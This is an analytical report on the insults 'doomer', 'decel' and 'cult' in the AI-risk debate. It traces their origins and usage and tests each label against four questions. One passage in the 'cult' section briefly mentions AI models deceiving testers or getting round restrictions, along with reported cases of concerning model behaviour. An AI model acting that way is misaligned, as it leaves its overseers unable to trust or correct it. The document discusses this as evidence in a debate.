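# "Doomer", "decel" and "cult": pejorative labels in the argument about AI risk

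## The word "doomer" and how it came to be used about AI

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who work on the question call their own estimate of its probability their P(doom), a shorthand that the programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. These estimates differ enormously. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, within a hundred years. The mean was 14.4% because a minority gave much higher figures.

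This report calls people safety advocates if they think existential risk from AI justifies research, regulation or a slowdown, and risk sceptics if they think it is negligible, unscientific or a distraction. Many safety advocates come from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists, though plenty belong to neither. EA is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation, and it has given AI safety both money and people. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, where writers first worked out many of the arguments about AI existential risk.

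Each side has short, unflattering names for the other. Such a name can serve as an appeal to ridicule, which means making a claim look absurd, or its holder look foolish, instead of giving a reason to think it false. Suppose an engineer argues that nobody knows how to check the goals of a system cleverer than its makers. A critic who answers "that's doomer talk" has left the argument where it was. A critic who describes a way of checking has answered it. But some labels are only short, and some unflattering descriptions are both true and relevant, so it helps to take a label apart before throwing it out. Four questions do most of the work:

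1. What does a person who uses the label claim about its target?
2. Is that claim true?
3. If it is true, does it bear on how likely or how bad the outcome is?
4. What argument is left when a plain description replaces the label?

Someone who says "she only thinks that because she's a doomer" is claiming that she tends to expect the worst, which may well be true. Her pessimism is a reason to lower her estimate if she has offered only a number, such as a 30% risk, but it has no bearing on an argument that other people can check. The remark therefore supports only a modest point about how far to trust her unaided judgement.

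### From peak oil to climate

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In March 2008 Patrick White reported in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* on internet forums whose members discussed peak oil, the point after which world oil production declines for good, and the social collapse they expected to follow. Some of them called themselves doomers. One, a Canadian named Paul Chefurka, ran a website that encouraged readers to eat lower on the food chain, alter their homes for the apocalypse and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Others on the forums had resigned themselves to collapse.

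Ten years later, users of the imageboard 4chan made "Doomer" the name of a cartoon character. They were drawing variations on Wojak, a plain line-drawn face, and giving them names that ended in "-oomer", after "boomer". The Doomer, who appeared in September 2018, was a man in his twenties who wore dark clothes and a beanie, smoked, and had "simply stopped trying". Kaitlyn Tiffany, writing about the meme in *The Atlantic* in February 2020, described young men who no longer looked for friends or partners and enjoyed nothing, because they knew the world was ending. The word still implied a prediction of disaster, but the meme made fun of the character's temperament.

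The word "doomer" spread beyond 4chan through the climate debate. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen published "What If We Stopped Pretending?" in *The New Yorker*, an essay arguing that it was too late to avert climatic catastrophe, and commentary on it brought the word to a general audience. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, went further in a self-published paper, telling readers to prepare for a near-term breakdown of civilisation. By March 2020 it had more than half a million downloads, and the BBC described it as the closest thing to a manifesto for self-described "climate doomers". The climate scientist Michael Mann dismissed the paper as "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and argued that "doomist" framing leads to the same inaction as outright denial.

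That second complaint is a poor fit for AI. A climate doomer, in Mann's sense, thinks it is too late and so sees little point in cutting emissions, but most of the people now called AI doomers think there is still time and ask for research, treaties, licences or a halt. People who first met the word in the climate debate, or in the cartoon, may still take it to imply fatalism.

### Spring and summer 2023

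OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about hiring or credit, criticised the letter for giving speculative dangers too much attention. It also reports that safety advocates felt these critics often used pejoratives instead of arguments. Its examples include "fearmongering", "alarmism", "criti-hype" and comparisons with religion. "Doomer" is not among them, which suggests that the word came mainly from elsewhere.

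The word "doom" was also appearing in the press. On 27 April Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a post called "My views on 'doom'". He put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 20%, and the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50%. On 3 May *The Independent* ran a headline giving a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". A reader who took "doom" to mean extinction would have thought the risk was more than double Christiano's estimate for extinction. By mid-July *Fast Company* and Australia's ABC had both published explainers on P(doom), a term the ABC said had begun as a dark in-joke.

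"Doomer" was an obvious name for people who expected doom, and both camps used it. That spring, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. LessWrong users then argued over whether his bluntness helped. One supporter was encouraged that ordinary people seem to "err on the side of doomerism as often as the opposite". Another user replied that this was not good, since he did not agree with doomerism. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that likened the safety movement to a cult. On 9 July, a LessWrong user writing under the name Ruby opened a post by calling "doomer" a common term.

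TechTarget's trade-press explainer *Beyond AI doomerism* has the clearest account of who was using "doomer". Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the site that effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want AI developed as fast as possible, were among the main drivers of the word's use. He called it "basically a group signifier" that marks the speaker as e/acc and places the target in the opposing group. His account fairly describes how the word was used on Twitter but leaves out much of what people were saying in Berkeley.

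### One word, several meanings

The first of three complaints in Ruby (2023), *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, is that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have, I think AI will probably go badly" is stating a belief they can revise next week, whereas someone who says "I am a doomer" is claiming membership in a group. Ruby drew on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who holds that people cannot argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. Ruby argued that the label also divides people into doomers and not-doomers, each with friends who would find a change of mind awkward, and that discussion then shifts from evidence to people, who are easier to dismiss. Ruby admitted to having reacted to someone's unexpected P(doom) with surprise, in a way that put pressure on them.

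The second complaint is that outsiders apply the label, often unkindly, and few of the people it covers chose it. It rhymes with "boomer", as in "OK boomer".

Third, the word is ambiguous. Ruby started the post thinking that a doomer was someone with a P(doom) above about 80%. From a few questions at a party, Ruby learned that the word could also mean anyone who thinks AI is a big problem worth worrying about, even at 5%, or a member of the circle of researchers around MIRI.

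If three people put their P(doom) at 5%, 30% and 95%, only the third is a doomer in the strict sense, but all three are in the loose sense, as is any worried researcher who gave the median answer in the 2023 survey. Suppose a policy would halve the risk but delay AI by some years. For the first person, the risk would fall by 2.5 percentage points, and they might reasonably decide that the medicines lost to the delay matter more. For the second, it would fall by 15 points, and they would probably accept the policy. For the third, it would fall by 47.5 points, but the remaining 47.5% chance of catastrophe would still be higher than the second person's original estimate. The third person may well reject the policy as far too weak and ask for a ban. The claim that "the doomers want a slowdown" could therefore be false of the first person, who may not want any delay, and of the third, who may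 want a ban instead.

A person's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine which policy they support. Someone who puts it at 5% could still want the ban because they care a lot about future generations, while someone at 95% could work on technical research instead because they think no treaty would hold. People in the circle around MIRI differ too. Ruby's examples of that circle included Evan Hubinger, who by September 2026 led alignment work at Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI models. That month he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which alone does not put him over the strict threshold.

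Several of the post's eighteen comments objected strongly. One commenter used "doomer" for three beliefs that tend to occur together: a high P(doom), a "fast takeoff" in which AI has little effect on the world until it is already very dangerous, and an expectation that powerful models will behave as highly rational agents. The commenter wanted a word for all three, and "AI pessimist", the replacement Ruby preferred, covers only the first. This is a good objection, because a critic who thinks the three beliefs depend on one another needs some way to refer to them together. The same commenter suggested an easy solution, "MIRI-style pessimist", which Ruby liked.

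One commenter reported that people at Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety work, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, used "doomer" quite commonly to refer to a real cluster of views, often without meaning it as a slur. Ruby replied that the post was for these people, who wanted a decent conversation and had picked up the word as the default. A less forgiving commenter thought the purpose of any such label was to make an argument small enough to ignore, and advised treating anyone who uses one as unserious. Another thought the word hardly mattered, since social media would divide people into tribes whatever they called each other.

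One commenter defended "doomer" on the grounds that critics needed a name for the movement. People were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political programme, the commenter wrote, and others were bound to talk about it. "AI safety" would have been acceptable, but Yudkowsky had recently disowned the phrase. That left a choice between being inaccurate and being rude, and the commenter wrote, "I'll pick rude", promising to switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name for itself. It never has, so the complaint still has some force. But the complaint only justifies having a short name, and gives no reason to prefer one borrowed from a cartoon about a man who has stopped trying.

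### Substitutes, adoption and refusal

Most of the proposed replacements for "doomer" have failed. Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable" topics, and he wanted a name too blunt to stretch to anything else. Few people adopted it. "AI pessimist" also describes Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the best-known critics of the AI industry, who are pessimistic about AI but scathing about the doom position. "AI optimist" is just as ambiguous, since it could describe a safety advocate who thinks a treaty against superintelligence is achievable or the occasional person who expects AI to replace humanity and looks forward to it.

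Nevin Freeman looked for an alternative and chose "AI prepper", which recalls the survivalists of the oil forums and did not catch on. Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested terms such as "AGI eventualist" for people's views on whether and when anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across all kinds of tasks. He treated their views on extinction as a separate matter, whereas "doomer" combines the two. The three imaginary people above show why that distinction is needed, but it is hard to fit into a headline.

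Some safety advocates adopted the insult for themselves. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, billed an August 2025 episode with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as "VITALIK vs. AI DOOMER", with himself as the doomer. Ruby had acknowledged in 2023 that a label can stop being insulting, as "rats" mostly had for rationalists, but thought that even a friendly label would turn a belief into an identity. It is hard to tell how many others have followed Shapira. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who did fieldwork among AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that he had never heard any of them call themselves a doomer.

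The best-known rejection of the label came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Fortune (2025), reporting on the podcast of 30 July, quotes him as saying "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". The written profile in Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, says he gets "really angry" when someone says "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." His father died in 2006 of a rare illness, and within four years a new treatment had taken that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. He was saying that, having lost his father to a few years' delay, he did not need reminding of the value of faster science.

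Amodei's case suits the four questions. He says the people who call him a doomer mean that he wants to slow AI down. In its ordinary sense, the word also means that he expects catastrophe. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which makes him a doomer in Ruby's loose sense but not in the strict one. As for slowing AI down, he had called for controls on chip exports to China and opposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, while running one of the companies advancing AI fastest. None of this shows whether 25% is too high. A plain description of his positions, without the label, reveals a real disagreement over whether such controls make people safer or mostly protect the leading firms. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, took the second view when he said Amodei thinks AI "is so scary that only they should do it". Evidence could settle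 that claim, unlike the label "doomer". Amodei called it an outrageous lie.

### The word in 2026

A year later the press was using "doomer" as an ordinary name for one camp. On 15 September 2026 the news agency AFP sent out a guide to the AI debate, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Its first heading is "The doomers", and its first living example is Amodei, followed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 pause letter, and Yudkowsky. AFP put quotation marks round "cult" when it reported what accelerationists say about these people, but not round "doomers". The label covers both Amodei, who sells the technology, and Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped. The five's public risk estimates range from Hinton's all-things-considered 10–20% in 2024, through Bengio's 20% in 2023 and Amodei's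 25% in 2025, to more than 90% for Tegmark and more than 95% for Yudkowsky.

Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) appeared the same day. The German, Spanish, Italian and Polish versions kept the word "doomer", but others translated it. The French version, Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026), used "alarmists", which implies that they exaggerate. The Hungarian headline, Euronews' *AI-pesszimisták és -optimisták* (2026), used "AI pessimists", as Ruby had suggested earlier, although the article's web address still has "doomerek". The web address of the Portuguese version has "céticos" (sceptics), the word that English speakers tend to use for the other side.

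McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, wrote of "factions" and told readers that the debate is not a clash between two opposing sides. In opinion writing, the word and its relatives remained pejorative. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, used "doomsaying" to criticise executives who grow rich while warning of the apocalypse, accusing them more of self-interest than of gloom. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished "AI safety" from "AI doom", which lets a sceptic about extinction still support safety. On 3 December the aggregator RealClearPolitics listed an article by Eric Levitz of Vox as *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (2026). The linked copy's address contains "the case for optimism in the age of AI", so the aggregator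 may well have added the word "doomers" itself.

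## The word "decel" and the accelerationists who spread it

"Decel" comes from people who want AI to move faster. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates their movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), to 31 May 2022. That day the Twitter user @creatine_cycle announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and @zestular, a member of the group, replied with its name. On 1 June another member, "Beff Jezos", wrote that e/acc was what happens when machine-learning engineers have "had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers.

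Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded an AI hardware company. *Forbes* named him, against his will, in December 2023. He and a co-founder of the movement, known only as bayeslord, had been talking on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, sometimes to five or ten listeners. The "/acc" came from older Twitter labels for followers of the philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a process that speeds itself up. The "effective" was a joke about effective altruism (EA). Verdon said of EA that "we decided to troll them a bit" in a March 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

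### The case for going faster

The founders' own statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, followed in July 2022. It begins with the thermodynamic idea that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, with life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples. Its economic argument rests on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the founders' version, a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They treat companies and technologies as such a population, and argue that many competing experiments find what works, while a regulator, who has only a crude model of a chaotic economy, removes the variety that improvement depends on.

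The physics is the weakest part. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises both e/acc and its opponents, objected in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that people cannot work out what they ought to do from a tendency in nature. But the popular case for e/acc hardly needs the physics. Technology took most of humanity out of hunger and early death, and its makers keep little of the gain. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create. Caution therefore has victims too, though nobody can name the patient whom an uninvented drug would have saved. And when voters are frightened, governments make rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. In the March conversation Andreessen said that GDPR, the European privacy law, had already strengthened the big firms in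 this way. Bayeslord feared that training an AI model would one day need something like a billion-dollar drug trial.

All this assumes the danger is small. Torres quotes Verdon as saying that an existential catastrophe from AI has a "zero or near zero probability". Accelerationists add that if one system did turn dangerous, the best defence would be a thousand others controlled by many different people, which is one reason they like open-source models. They don't reject safety research altogether. Nadia Asparouhova, in her sympathetic essay *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, winter 2024), quotes bayeslord insisting that "reliability engineering is valuable work".

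### Where "decel" came from

The long form, *decelerationist*, is older than e/acc. Wiktionary quotes a 2014 book about the Occupy movement that uses it for people who want slower, more local politics. The e/acc founders' notes of July 2022 mention "proponents of deceleration" but don't use the word "decel".

The earliest use of the short form "decel" that can be dated with confidence is in a conversation on 3 March 2023. Verdon complained of a "decel psyop", and Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, said that "the problem is the decels". Later someone asked what the decels were currently proposing, and nobody needed the word explained, so it must have been in use for some time. It is not known who coined it.

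Torres suggested that "decel" is "presumably a play on" "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", a name for men in online communities who blame women for their lack of a sex life. This is unproven, because "decel" is also the first part of "decelerationist", but similar coinages support Torres's suggestion. Verdon said "doomercel" in the same conversation, and in December 2023 Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, listed "safetycels" among the tribes of tech Twitter. Neither word can be short for anything to do with speed, so their "-cel" almost certainly comes from "incel". At the least, some people who used "decel" heard the insult in it and coined similar words.

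From the start, accelerationists who used the word also made claims about decels' motives. Verdon said that decels want to slow things down because a slow system is easier to control from the top. Masad described them as typically rich and isolated, and thought that people who lack discipline in their own lives long for a world government to provide it. These claims about character don't address the arguments for a pause.

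### The manifesto, the boardroom and the dictionary

The movement's best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" beside "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as names for one long campaign against technology, and put Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints". He did not use the word "decel", but 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* did, explaining the essay as a battle between good accelerationists and evil "decels". Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their 2023 conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and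 Ben Horowitz*, on New Year's Day.

A month after the manifesto appeared, four of OpenAI's six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) noted that the "more lurid accounts" blamed an EA tribe of "decelerationists". One of the most lurid was Solana's *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, which said that "a handful of decel cult members" had hacked the non-profit that controlled the company, and called one director, Helen Toner, the "decel queen of darkness".

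Solana's own article gives a reason for doubt. It quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from "a breakdown in communication". The directors could still have had private worries about speed, and Solana thought one of them, Ilya Sutskever, might have. Two other directors had links to EA, which is weak evidence of why they voted as they did, but the word "decel" made it look like an explanation. Altman himself had asked the US Senate for regulation that spring, so a loose definition of "decel" would include him.

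In December 2023, NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* used "decels" for anyone hesitant about AI's risks. On 29 July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that progress should be deliberately slowed. Cambridge did not mark the word as disapproving. Its example came from a TechCrunch article published three days after Altman's firing. The article counted the signatories of the March 2023 pause letter as decels, but added that "The decels are still in favor of building new AI tech".

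### Four people, one label

As accelerationists usually use it, "decel" covers people with several different positions. Yudkowsky wants a ban, while the pause letter asked for a six-month halt. Other people want laboratories to pass safety tests before they release a model, and some want engineers to take more care but have no particular law in mind. If a government introduced a compulsory three-week test, Yudkowsky would think it almost worthless, the letter's signatories would think it a start, and the people who asked for testing would have what they wanted. Some of those who only want more care might oppose it as red tape. An accelerationist who shows that a permanent ban would forfeit enormous medical progress has therefore answered Yudkowsky but not the others.

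"Decel" implies that a person wants to slow technology down, which is true of some of the people it is applied to and false of others. Even when it is true, it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. It is relevant to the downsides of a policy, which makes "decel" a little more useful than "doomer", a word that describes only what a person expects. Replacing "decel" with a plain description, such as "she wants a six-month pause, and a delay that long would do a lot of harm", leaves a serious argument.

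### What a reply about delay has to show

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What is up with e/acc* fairly summarized the argument by saying that accelerationists see people who want to slow or ban AI as they would see people who would have banned penicillin. The comparison holds if a rogue AI is so unlikely that AI can be expected to save far more lives than it takes.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On these rough figures, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Counting future generations would lower the threshold, and counting dangers that the delay itself creates,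 such as a government with a monopoly on AI, would raise it.

The threshold is low, which helps safety advocates, but it applies to the *reduction* in risk, not the risk itself, so putting the chance of extinction at 30% is not enough to answer the accelerationist. If a pause only gives laboratories time to stockpile chips, or lets another country catch up, the risk is still 30% and 6 million people have died without any benefit. To answer well, safety advocates have to explain what people would do with the extra year and why that would make the outcome safer. An accelerationist has to show that the pause would reduce the risk by less than the threshold, or that the risk was already close to zero, as Verdon believes.

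Calling delay "murder" doesn't help settle whether slowing AI down or speeding it up would lead to more deaths. If people who slow AI down are murderers because of deaths they could have foreseen, then people who speed it up are murderers too if it kills anyone in a way they could have foreseen.

### Refusing the choice

The most influential reply was *My techno-optimism*, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. Buterin conceded the accelerationists' main premise, writing that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high", and said that arguments for slowing technology made him very uneasy. But he made an exception for AI, arguing that it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours and could, at worst, cause human extinction. He also distrusted plans to save the world by giving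 a small group extreme and opaque power, a worry he shared with Verdon.

Buterin's alternative was "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. A supporter of d/acc can therefore want faster progress on some technologies, such as air filtration against pandemics, and caution about others, such as easier ways of making pathogens. However, defences often arrive only after the first disaster, as they did with smog, and that would be too late if the first disaster killed everyone. The approach therefore needs defences to be ready beforehand, or AI to be slowed until they are.

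Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, shared the unease about slowing technology but pointed out that people have been good at giving up dangerous products, such as asbestos and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and that restricting a technology can itself be progress. He was also struck by the name "d/acc". He observed that visions that survive tend to have good labels but also to acquire tribes, and that "tribe is often the enemy of good thought". By Santiago Cortés's count, e/acc already had at least seven sub-labels.

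The 404 Media writer who covered the manifesto made the same complaint about the word's scope when he predicted that readers would call him a decel although he loved "hammers, my Nintendo Switch, and indoor plumbing". William MacAskill, a founder of EA, has warned that technological stagnation could itself raise the risk of extinction, which is close to Verdon's view. Verdon has said that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things". They disagree mostly about AI, but "decel" makes it sound as if they disagree about technology in general.

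### The "decel president"

In 2025 Emanuel Maiberg applied the label to Donald Trump, who is not known as a safety advocate. His 404 Media report, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, mocked the accelerationists who had supported Trump. According to the summary in Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, Trump earned the label by instigating a brain drain and imposing tariffs that hurt technology companies.

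The joke works well because it holds accelerationists to their own standard. If slowing technology is the offence, a tariff on computer parts may be worse than a safety test. But a decel in Cambridge's sense believes that technology is moving dangerously fast, and Trump was accused only of slowing it down with his policies. The word had come to include anyone who causes a slowdown, whether or not they want one.

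The word "decel" had become broad enough to include Elon Musk. In the March 2023 conversation, Verdon praised him as a man who wanted to "accelerate to the stars". Later that month Musk signed the pause letter, and for that reason Cambridge's example names him as a decel. By the time of the Trump report he was an effective accelerationist again.

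## Calling AI safety a cult

The best-known version of the cult charge is in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that Marc Andreessen published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He describes the people who want to restrict AI with two terms that economists use for supporters of Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol. "Baptists" sincerely believed in the ban, and "bootleggers" made money from it. Andreessen thinks the campaign for AI regulation has both, and that the bootleggers, who want the government to protect them from competitors, usually get their way.

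He then admits that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and gives two arguments about extinction. One is that AI has no goals because it is not alive. He says evolution made animals fight to survive, but AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. Safety advocates reply that a system only has to pursue a target effectively to be dangerous, and that a chess program does this without being alive.

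Andreessen also argues that nobody can test the claim, and asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near. The usual reply is that people can't test extinction itself, but they can test for the steps that would lead to it, such as models deceiving their testers or getting round restrictions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026). Such cases don't show that extinction is likely, but they are the kind of evidence Andreessen was asking for, and many tests that found no such behaviour would have supported his side.

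Andreessen found the safety advocates' position so extreme that he questioned their motives. He suggested that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that "AI risk" has turned into a cult.

The four questions are easiest to apply to the claim about pay. Many safety researchers are indeed paid to study the risk, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so there is equal reason to be careful with unsupported claims from either side. Readers who discount both are left with the arguments about goals and testing, which Andreessen had already given.

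To support the word "cult", Andreessen quoted part of Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and added his own glosses in square brackets. The believers are "AI risk doomers", the transformation is "the arrival of AI", and the dramatic events that alone can change the world are bans and airstrikes on data centres. The later parts of the definition fit less well. They describe a disaster followed by a purified world that rewards believers. Yudkowsky expects a disaster that kills everyone, believers included, so Andreessen has to write "AI bans" for the purified world and suggest that the reward is being proved right. With glosses this loose, the definition would also fit campaigners against nuclear weapons. Its opening words also fit Andreessen, who wrote in the same essay that AI is quite possibly the most important and best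 thing our civilisation has ever created.

He also explains that experts who agree with the supposed cult have been pulled into it. If only the experts who doubt the risk are treated as sensible, no expert's opinion can count as evidence of the risk. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" is therefore a fair question to ask about his explanation too.

### A stronger case for the charge

Critics who know the community better have more evidence for the label. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' main annual ceremony. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) describes a choir of 28, liturgical readings and chandeliers that went dark one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold also helps run LessWrong and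 has described his role in the community as that of a "village priest".

Duncan's larger complaint is that friendships, love affairs and grants connect many of the people who work in AI laboratories, safety institutes and the charities that fund safety research. In a community like that, someone who stops believing in the risk may lose friends and a job at the same time. Selection makes this worse, because most people who join already find the argument gripping, and some of them later choose research topics and award grants to newcomers who find it gripping too. A whole field could therefore come to share a mistake without anybody lying.

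Some groups on the edge of the community have done serious harm. Duncan mentions psychological workshops that former participants describe as coercive. The worst case is the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. The Associated Press and other news organisations have linked the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between 2022 and 2025. The dead include a landlord, a border patrol agent, the parents of one member and two of the group's associates. The Zizians met through rationalist circles but had fallen out with them by 2019, when police arrested Ziz and three others at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. The deaths have no obvious connection with stopping AI, so they are better evidence of what can happen to isolated people on the edge of this community than of the effects of believing in AI risk. Still, insiders recognise a pattern, and in 2025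 the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan published an article called "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?"

The charge behind the word "cult" is that many of the people who warn about AI risk expect a catastrophe, know one another well, and belong to a community whose fringe has gone badly wrong. That is a good reason to check their conclusions for bias and to give little weight to a P(doom) someone picked up from friends, but it has no bearing on whether a system smarter than its makers would be safe.

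One way to check whether the community inflates its estimates of the risk is to look at estimates from people with no stake in the Berkeley community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their careers in academic machine learning, have both put the risk at 10% or more. The median estimate among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%. These figures are far below Yudkowsky's, as one would expect if the community did inflate its estimates, but they are also well above zero.

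Sceptics can also point out that every earlier group that predicted the end of the world was wrong. This record is some evidence against new predictions, although nobody would have survived to record a correct one. It is strong evidence against a prophecy that rests on a leader's authority, but much weaker evidence against an argument whose steps anyone can read and challenge.

Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before Andreessen. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", one of several essays on the subject from December 2007, he argued that ordinary loyalty and dislike of outsiders are enough to make a group go wrong, even without a bad cause or a wicked leader. He compared resisting this to running an air conditioner, since the house warms up again once it is switched off. He didn't think a group could protect itself by calling its cause "rationality", and he used the followers of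 the novelist Ayn Rand as a warning. He thought "Cultish, yes or no?" was the wrong question and preferred "How much cultishness and where?" Another essay, "Cultish Countercultness", describes the opposite mistake of being so nervous about cults that one avoids any group with an unusual aim.

His version of the question gets more informative answers. The community's Solstice is quite cultish, but its handling of disagreement about Anthropic is much less so. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan describes regularly going to parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct", a mix that would be unusual in a cult.

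### The whole industry as a cult

Some critics would apply the cult label to Andreessen as well. In 2023 Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru introduced the term "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will remake human bodies and minds, produce a superhuman intelligence and spread it through space. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" that promises immortality and a paradise in space. Torres includes accelerationists in it and describes their quarrel with doomers as a family dispute, mostly about timing.

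Torres draws the religious parallel but still considers AI dangerous. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build AGI is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Andreessen uses "cult" to suggest that the danger is imaginary, whereas Torres uses "religion" for people they think are creating it. Because the two make the same comparison and reach opposite conclusions, it can't settle how dangerous AI is.

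The fullest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan accepts that the label is useful for naming assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share and outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future. In Brennan's comparison, a medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as voting and free speech, and would need a name for it. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

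Brennan also thinks the philosophy matters less than it seems. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years, not on what they think about future generations. That is a factual question, and the acronym doesn't help to answer it. The acronym also groups together people who disagree about how powerful AI will be. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected in the same article that the label is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Torres replied that a movement this powerful and dangerous gives people good reason to be upset.

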